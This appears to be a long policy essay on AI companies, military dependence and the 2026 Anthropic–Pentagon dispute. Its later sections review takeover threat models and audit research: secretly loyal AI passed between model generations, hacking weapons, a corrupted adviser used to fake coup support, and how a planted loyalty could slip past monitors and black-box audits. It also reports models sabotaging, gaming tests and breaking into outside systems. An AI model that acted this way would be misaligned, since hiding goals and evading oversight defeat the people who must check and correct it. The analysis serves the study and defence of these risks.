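Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed about how the military could use it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that all the work in Maven had moved months earlier. A month later, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that the Pentagon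 had finished replacing Claude, with no effect on operations. People who build applications on Palantir's software now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Michael and Sankar both have an interest in saying the change went smoothly, and neither has published a comparison. CSIS quotes Michael as saying, while Claude was still in use, that he could not easily turn on other models because fitting a model into classified systems takes so much effort. Anthropic therefore had the classified networks to itself for more than a year, even though its rivals had comparable models. Getting through the security approvals first gave it an advantage that its rivals could copy within months.

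Palantir looks harder to replace than the AI companies. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, all of whom would have to learn a new system if Palantir left. Palantir's Maven contract also has a ceiling of more than $1 billion, compared with $200 million for each AI company's 2025 contract. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027.

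### Who gains when one company is far ahead?

A company with a large and lasting lead would be in a much better position. Teece argues that an inventor whose product is hard to copy can take its time to build or buy the assets it lacks, and can get good terms from partners in the meantime. There are many small drone makers, so the company could make them compete with one another. It could also sell designs while keeping the model to itself. A rival can take a drone apart, as General Electric did with the scanner, but by then the model may have produced a better drone.

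Teece's account of the petrochemical industry suggests how an AI company could keep its customers dependent. Some firms license a chemical process but keep the recipe for its catalyst secret. A factory that breaks the licence may lose its supply of catalyst and have to close. An AI company could similarly withhold the next version of its model from an army that had come to rely on it. The old version might keep working on the army's own computers, but it would fall behind, which matters a great deal if progress is fast. Segal warns that AI companies could already cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute.

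But Teece allows for one serious threat even to an inventor whom nobody can copy: someone else may control access to a specialised asset the inventor needs. He adds that this can rarely happen without a government's help. It is a minor exception in most industries but close to the rule for weapons, because the government controls the test ranges and explosives licences and alone can authorise an attack. A company far ahead of its rivals could therefore demand a high price and probably a say over how the army used its model, but it would still need the government's consent to field anything. It could avoid needing that consent only if its model were good enough for the company to manage without the assets the government controls, a possibility that Davidson and Cotra take seriously.

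The government also needs some assets from the companies, such as secure computing. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, calls computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Until those exist, a company that can offer secure computing as well as the best model has more bargaining power.

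### The army has to change as well

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to benefit from a new way of fighting, a force needs enough money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so attached to battleships that it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields and changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to do the same and failed.

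Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected Project Maven to be easy to adopt, because software that reads drone video threatens nobody's career. He thought swarms of cheap drones would be harder to adopt, because they could make expensive aircraft and the pilots who run the Air Force less important. So far he has been right about Maven, whose number of users doubled within nine months. The Pentagon now plans a command for autonomous warfare. Horowitz's work suggests that this could matter more than another drone contract, because armies adopt new methods when officers who specialise in them can win promotion.

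When several companies have similar models, the theory implies that buying one gives an army little advantage, because commercial technology spreads quickly and other countries can get much the same thing. In the mid-nineteenth century, every army in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. With AI, the advantage would likewise go to the army that reorganised best rather than to the model's maker.

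If one company is far ahead, it could decide which country's armed forces get the better model, and its choice could shift the military balance between countries. But those forces would benefit only as fast as they could retrain their people and change their plans. For example, they would gain little from a good drone swarm design if they kept spending their money on crewed jets.

The theory can also apply to a company that wants its own force. The company has plenty of money and would have no senior officers attached to older weapons. Horowitz thinks younger organisations usually find it easier to adopt something new, although critics doubt that age is a good measure of flexibility. But the company would lack practice. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. A company whose AI ran the whole force might learn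 much faster, partly in simulations, but no one has tested this in a war.

### What only a force in the field can learn

Armies also have a steady supply of information about what happens in combat, which no company can manufacture. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that once intelligence is abundant, whatever remains scarce will be valuable, including laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks that collect combat data. He gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. After pilots complained about its range and its performance at altitude, engineers fitted a different engine, the Merlin, and it became one of the most important aircraft of the war. A model without access to the pilots' complaints would be solving the wrong problem.

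Maven has already improved in this way. Stanley said the Pentagon's developers send new algorithms to operators, who rework the whole process around them. The 2025 contracts give AI companies some access to this experience through briefings, test data and embedded engineers. But the companies cannot take the classified data to their own data centres for training, so most of what the armed forces learn stays with them. When the Pentagon drops a supplier, it keeps the data and can use it to test the next company's model.

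SpaceX is in a better position than the other AI companies to get combat feedback. Lavelle wants every American aircraft, patrol and submarine to send its data home within seconds through satellite networks like Starlink. SpaceX would then carry the data, though it might not be able to read it. To get combat feedback of its own, an AI company would need a force already fighting, or a foreign army willing to share what it learned.

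A large lead in AI would make combat feedback less important, but not worthless. A very capable model could predict many of an enemy's likely countermeasures and prepare a response to each, but only contact with the enemy would show which response to use.

### The Chinese arrangement

In China, companies have much less room to bargain. Segal describes a policy of military-civil fusion, under which technologies with both civilian and military uses move quickly from companies to the armed forces. The companies' interests do not always match the state's, he writes, but the Communist Party is clearly in command. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. In November 2020, days after the businessman Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the regulators halted a share sale by his company Ant Group that would have been the world's largest.

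A Chinese AI company that refused the army a model could therefore expect to lose much more than a contract. Segal counts the stability of this relationship among China's advantages over the United States. A private arsenal is even less likely in China than in the United States, because the party would probably step in long before a company had a weapon.

The Chinese Communist Party can order a company to hand over its best model, but that does not guarantee the army will use it well. Officers would still have to change how they train and fight, and China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its forces can learn from exercises, simulations and what they observe of other countries' wars, while the United States has records of 13,000 recent strikes, including those that went wrong.

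## When a company and its government disagree, which one gives way?

An American AI company can refuse its government and take it to court, which a Chinese company could hardly do. Anthropic did both in 2026. It never accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude, and the Pentagon, which never accepted Anthropic's restrictions, had moved its classified work to other companies' models by October.

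### The two uses Anthropic refused

In one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

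The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model would strengthen that second objection, though it might remove the first.

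The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who would decide how Claude could be used. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

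Michael also distrusted Anthropic because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. News reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

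### From ultimatum to ban in three days

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from defence contracts. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as a security risk and as a necessity. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has decided whether the government's power under it to put its own orders first also lets it change a model's terms of use.

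Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of the Pentagon's targeting software.

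The two sides kept negotiating. On 2 March Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The two sides never signed it, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

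### Two laws, two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under one of them. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | On the majority's reading, "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
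| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First order | Lin suspended the designation on 26 March | Judges left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Ruling | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | Judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied Section 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The undisputed evidence showed that it could not. Once the Pentagon installs a model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down, or see what users ask it. The Pentagon must test and approve any new version before it replaces the old one.

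Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorised. But she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

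The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

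Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning. They held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not reassure them, because the company decides through training what each new version will do, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

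Katsas and Rao reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lin on free speech. They held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported stricter regulation of AI. They also held that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being designated too.

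Katsas and Rao are right that a company shapes what its model will do even if it cannot interfere with the installed copy. But this is true of every AI company, so their reasoning would let the Pentagon designate any supplier whose model refuses something a user wants. OpenAI says its agreement has much the same limits, yet the Pentagon did not designate OpenAI. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The Pentagon gave up very little in that deal if he was right, but if he was wrong, Anthropic's restrictions alone cannot explain its treatment. To Segal, the Pentagon appeared to be trying to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms.

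On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

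### What each side could do to the other

Hegseth's order to contractors was the government's most serious threat to Anthropic. Losing the Pentagon contract would have cost the company little by comparison. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and supply much of the computing power that Claude runs on. If they had obeyed the order, Anthropic might have been unable to serve its other customers. Lin suspended the order within a month. In May, SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important suppliers, agreed to rent chips to Anthropic.

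Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had raised concerns with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue figures are a plaintiff's estimates of its own losses, and the government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave that growth little weight because it came after she had suspended the measures.

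Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said the Section 3252 designation would still let contractors use Claude for non-military work. But a cautious contractor may avoid Anthropic anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

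Anthropic could do much less to the Pentagon. It could refuse to sell new versions, but it had no way to switch off Claude or even to check whether users were respecting its two restrictions. The Pentagon depended on Claude most in the first weeks of the war with Iran, before models from Anthropic's rivals were ready. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic was willing to help, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had withdrawn its engineers during the war.

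The 180 days planned for replacing Claude ran out at the beginning of September, before the Pentagon had finished moving its classified work. Lin's March order had eased the pressure for a while. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* mentions reports that the administration let employees and contractors keep using Claude after the order. The government thus needed more than six months to stop relying on Anthropic, though it had taken one day to punish the company's open refusal.

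Anthropic did win back part of the government with a better model. In April it announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk only weeks before.

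By September the administration was openly divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic's strength in cybersecurity probably persuaded officials to listen to it, but the designation remained in place.

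The dispute is weak evidence about a company that wants to arm itself. Anthropic refused two uses of its own product, but never asked for weapons or command of armed people. It told the government what it was doing, so officials did not have to uncover a secret plan. Its rivals had models of similar quality and wanted the work. A company far ahead of all its competitors could have held out for better terms, but the government would also have had more reason to take it over.

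### Starlink and the off switch

SpaceX had much more leverage over Ukraine's army than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its hackers disabled a satellite service that Ukraine's forces relied on. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. The army came to depend on tens of thousands of terminals to command units, fly drones and aim artillery. Governments and donors paid for many of them, but SpaceX ran the satellites and controlled where the terminals worked.

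In September 2022 Musk refused to let Ukraine use Starlink for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first said that engineers had cut coverage while Ukrainian drone boats were on their way. Isaacson soon corrected the account. Coverage near Crimea had not been on, and Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

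Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told a senior engineer in September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. The report cited three people familiar with the order. At least 100 terminals lost service. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that troops lost contact with drones and failed to surround Russian forces at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav that November, so the shutdown may have delayed the advance without stopping it.

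In February 2026 SpaceX used the same control against Russia, whose troops had obtained terminals through middlemen and mounted some on attack drones. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked every terminal in the country that Ukraine had not approved, cutting a link Russian units had come to rely on. AFP calculated that Ukraine soon afterwards retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. Russia was also restricting Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers used heavily, so losing Starlink was probably only part of the reason.

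Unlike Ukraine, the United States could regulate SpaceX and cancel its American contracts, but it still found the company hard to punish. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the capsule NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. The Pentagon replaced Claude in months, but no other company could have taken over most of its launches that quickly.

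Owning the physical system gave SpaceX more leverage than a good model gave Anthropic. Much of the difference comes from who runs the product after the sale. SpaceX operates Starlink every day, so it can deny service in a single province for an afternoon. Anthropic supplied a copy of Claude that ran on computers the company could not access. If the Pentagon had instead sent its requests to servers Anthropic controlled, the company could have blocked some of them, as it can with ordinary customers.

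SpaceX was also hard to replace. Its closest rival in Ukraine, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has less than a tenth as many satellites. A model with no close competitor might give its owner a similar advantage without any hardware, at least until someone caught up.

But Musk could only withhold a service, which let him hinder an attack by Ukraine's army but not order one. SpaceX was also subject to its own government, which licenses its launches and radio frequencies. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink to press for a deal on minerals, though Musk denied it. If the report is right, American officials thought they could use SpaceX's control over the service as leverage of their own.

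### Should a company be able to refuse?

The economics writer Noah Smith regretfully sides with the government in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He dislikes how Hegseth behaved and is a friend of Amodei's. He draws on Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and argues against Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025.

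Thompson argues that voters chose the president, who is responsible for the armed forces, and that nobody elected Amodei. Amodei himself has compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Thompson writes that if a private company had invented the bomb and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy that company. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

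A company that declines a contract has no veto as long as the customer can buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon did so within hours. Thompson accepts that today's models do not rival the American military, and his argument is about where AI is heading. It would be much stronger against a company with no competitors, whose refusal would decide what the armed forces could do, but it is a weak defence of what Hegseth did in 2026. It also requires great trust in elected officials, although an elected president could use mass surveillance to stay in power.

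Ball partly agrees with Thompson. He thinks private firms probably should not impose policy limits on the military, and that the military probably should not accept them. But the Biden and Trump administrations both accepted them, and he thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. Instead the government threatened Anthropic with a measure he considers reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball thinks this showed every investor that the government may ruin a company that refuses its terms, and that private property means little if officials can override it by citing national security.

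The courts stopped the broadest measures within a month and Anthropic has kept growing, which is one answer to Ball. But Anthropic could afford two lawsuits against the government. A small drone maker or software firm might sign whatever the Pentagon sent it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, the effect Ball worries about.

Smith replies to Ball that the question is one of force, not law or property. A state that a private militia can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone. This is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working cannon. Amodei and others in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, so Smith thinks a company that demands full control of it is asking to own the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. If one company controlled a superintelligent AI, he writes, its chief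 executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". He expects any government to try to take control before that happens. In his view, AI companies can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

Arms manufacturers have long had a third choice. Private companies build America's bombers and ballistic missiles, but only the state may use them. A monopoly on force limits who may fight, and it does not require the state to own every factory or punish a supplier that turns down an order. Smith moves towards this position when he asks why the law does not regulate AI agents as it regulates guns and tanks. Congress could write such rules in advance and apply them to every AI company, instead of a minister punishing one company after a quarrel.

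Smith also says little about who would control the AI once the state had it. A president with sole command of a superintelligent model could be as dangerous as a chief executive with one, and would already have an army. A more immediate problem, raised by one of Smith's readers, is that if officials can designate a company merely because they dislike what it does, a Democratic administration could designate SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril.

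## Could a company gain control of forces that others build?

SpaceX could withhold Starlink from Ukraine's army, but it could not order that army to attack anyone. A company could command forces that a state had built only if the state fielded weapons that operate without people and those weapons carried out the company's commands. The company would not need its own factories, explosives licences or test ranges, because the state would provide them.

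In the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two ways a company could gain control of forces that others build. It could make its AI secretly loyal to the company before the army receives it, or it could hack the weapons after the army has fielded them. Both become easier if one company's AI designs most military systems. The military's dependence on one supplier would also give that company power, even if its AI had no secret loyalty.

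| | Secret loyalty | Intrusion | Dependence on one supplier | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Weapons act without a person | The same, unless the aim is only to disable them | Not needed | People operate most weapons |
| Spread | Enough units to overawe the rest of the army | The same | AI in most essential jobs | Many AI tools, few autonomous weapons |
| Who holds the model copies | Either side | Easier if the company runs the servers | The company, or it controls new versions | The Pentagon holds its classified copies |
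| Networks | A way to signal the weapons, or AI that can judge when to act | A way into many systems at once | A link to the company, for service or updates | Maven is networked, stored drones are not |
| Suppliers | One company's AI behind most systems | Software that most systems share | No good substitute | Several for models, one for the Maven platform |

In April 2025 Forethought's researchers wrote that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. That still seems right, because a person steers the typical small attack drone and people approve the targets that Maven proposes. Even if a company secretly controlled every language model in the Pentagon, it would not have soldiers under its command.

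### A loyalty passed from model to model

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) distinguishes narrow loyalties from broad ones. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one fixed action in response to one signal, while a model with a broad loyalty keeps looking for chances to help its master and uses its own judgement. A narrow loyalty might be enough in a drone, but the AI that builds the drone's software would need a broader one, because it would have to recognise a chance to help its master and get its work past inspectors.

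Forethought's researchers imagine a chief executive who has replaced most of the company's staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation builds the next and passes on the loyalty, until one of them designs weapons for the army. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that at first perhaps only the AI doing research inside the company would be loyal.

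This partly answers the objection that a general-purpose model would not fly a drone, because the loyal model only has to help build the specialised systems that do. But the loyalty would then have to survive in many separate programs that different contractors write and test. The army's own checks would also come late, since the tampering might be several generations old by the time officers inspected a weapon.

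The plan needs AI that does most AI research, and companies are moving towards this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still choose the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. Companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will develop its successors without human involvement.

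Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI that develops bad aims by accident, but an executive's orders could spread in the same way, and few people would be watching. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. If 1,000 records in one week dealt with planting a loyalty, the monitors flagged them at the ordinary rate, and people picked flags at random, the chance of anyone reading one would be at most about one in a thousand. Good monitors should flag such records at a far higher rate, unless they have the same loyalty.

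An executive who tried this in 2026 would still have to deceive a large research staff. Davidson said in 2025 that AI was not yet clever enough to hide a sophisticated loyalty. He cited an Anthropic experiment with a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Testers who could try a million inputs would probably notice something odd. Banerjee and Aarne also judge in *AI Integrity* (2026) that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf.

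There are signs of the missing abilities, though. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained to sabotage the company received a suspicious request. In its private reasoning, it raised the possibility that the request was a test and that behaving well might give it more freedom for sabotage later. But it also wrote there that it had a hidden goal, a mistake that a competent saboteur would avoid.

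Davidson thinks secret loyalties are more plausible than AI that turns against people by accident and hides it, because someone would be working hard to create and conceal the loyalties. The closest public case was crude and may not have been planned. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. They noticed within days because the searches appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning. xAI said the behavior was unintended.

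### Breaking into the weapons

Both an AI company and a foreign state could attempt intrusion, because it requires no tampering during training. An AI company would have an advantage if its unreleased model found flaws much faster than the army's defenders could fix them. In the Forethought scenario, the attacker disables part of the force and takes over the rest.

Breaking into thousands of different machines one at a time would be impractical, so an attacker needs flaws that many machines share. Forethought's researchers think one company's AI might create such flaws by reusing software across most of the weapons it designs, especially if the army is in a hurry. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar danger in civilian software, where a few coding models now write much of the code. A corrupted coding model could put weaknesses into the software of banks, contractors and government agencies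 at the same time.

AI can already break into some real systems. Anthropic reported in 2026 that four of its models had entered outside organisations' computers during security exercises that were mistakenly given internet access. This is weak evidence that AI could take control of weapons, because armies can isolate them from public networks. A one-way attack drone is also stored without power most of the time, when no intruder can reach it, and it usually needs a pilot to fly it.

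Disabling an army's weapons would be easier than making them fight for someone else. Disabling them might help a company that already had its own force, but a company relying on forces that others build has none. It would have to take control of the weapons, and it could not do so in useful numbers until armies kept many autonomous machines switched on and connected.

Forethought recommends that defenders use the most capable hacking models to search military systems, AI companies and other critical targets for security flaws before anyone else gets those models. This protection probably requires the least extra effort, since armies already want secure weapons. But whoever does the searching could keep a few flaws secret, so the researchers want several groups to monitor the work.

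### When the army cannot do without one company

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that armies will need AI to defend against other armies' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. She expects every country's military eventually to depend on AI completely. If one company's AI is vastly better than the rest, no other system will be able to defend against it, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If that AI followed the company's chief executive instead of the chain of command, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the American government.

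An army's dependence on a company's AI would give the company power even if the AI were perfectly honest. The company could block some of the army's actions by threatening to withhold the next version, but it could not order an attack.

Cotra's argument depends on a large lead, which no company has. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models of similar quality. It would have had a harder choice if the alternatives had been two years behind and its weapons had needed Claude to work.

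Controlling the advice that officers receive might matter sooner than controlling weapons. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that all the officers rely on, so that it tells them simultaneously that a coup has broad military support. This fits Naunihal Singh's theory that plotters win by convincing each unit that the others have given in. A corrupted adviser could be more persuasive than a captured radio station because it could answer each officer's doubts.

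A company could try to gain control without autonomous weapons by deceiving officers through the software that advises them. The more than 100,000 people who use Maven can choose among several companies' models, which protects against one bad model, but they reach all of them through Palantir's software. Officers can still telephone one another, so the deception would have to work quickly. The company would also need some officers already on its side to carry out physical actions, such as surrounding a parliament.

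### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

An army would want to check a model for hidden aims before trusting it with weapons. Researchers measure how well such checks work by planting an aim in a model and asking other people to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early blind trial in which three of four teams found the aim. The team that failed could only question the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

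Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran the first such test on secret loyalties. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage extremist users to commit harmful acts that would help a particular politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger this behaviour, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that lacked the trigger conditions.

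Auditors then tried five standard methods of getting each model to reveal its loyalty, with 30 attempts for each. They never succeeded without knowing which politician the model served, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best method worked 17 per cent of the time. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

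Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was bad, an AI monitor gave its highest warning to seven of 100 sampled conversations, and five of those seven were bad. About 12 of the 100 should have been bad, so the highest warning probably missed more than half of the bad ones. One correct warning is still enough to start an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger caution that a more skilful attacker could use data that looks innocent, and an executive who controlled the data might not let auditors see it.

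*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of hidden behaviour, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, and were trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of trials when the investigator could only chat, and in 58 per cent with the best extra tool. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of trials on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

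These percentages might be too pessimistic. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and some of the test models may barely have had the behaviour it was looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that in a separate check, only seven of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed the behaviour. That check used versions built on a smaller model than the one used for the main results, so it gives only limited reason to doubt those results.

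Experienced people can catch sabotaged models that automated auditing misses. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The researcher identified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had detected incriminating conversations with the other two, but its report did not single them out from thousands of others. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors.

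*Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a model may be unable to report its own objective, so asking it is not reliable. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that models could tell alignment tests from ordinary use when asked to.

Reading a model's internal activity could avoid both problems, but the results are mixed. In AuditBench, tools that did this helped less than the best questioning methods. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging, since its detectors caught sabotage and deception that the model never put into words.

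Companies' own audits have also failed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. The models involved were not secretly working for anyone and did not try to hide what they had done.

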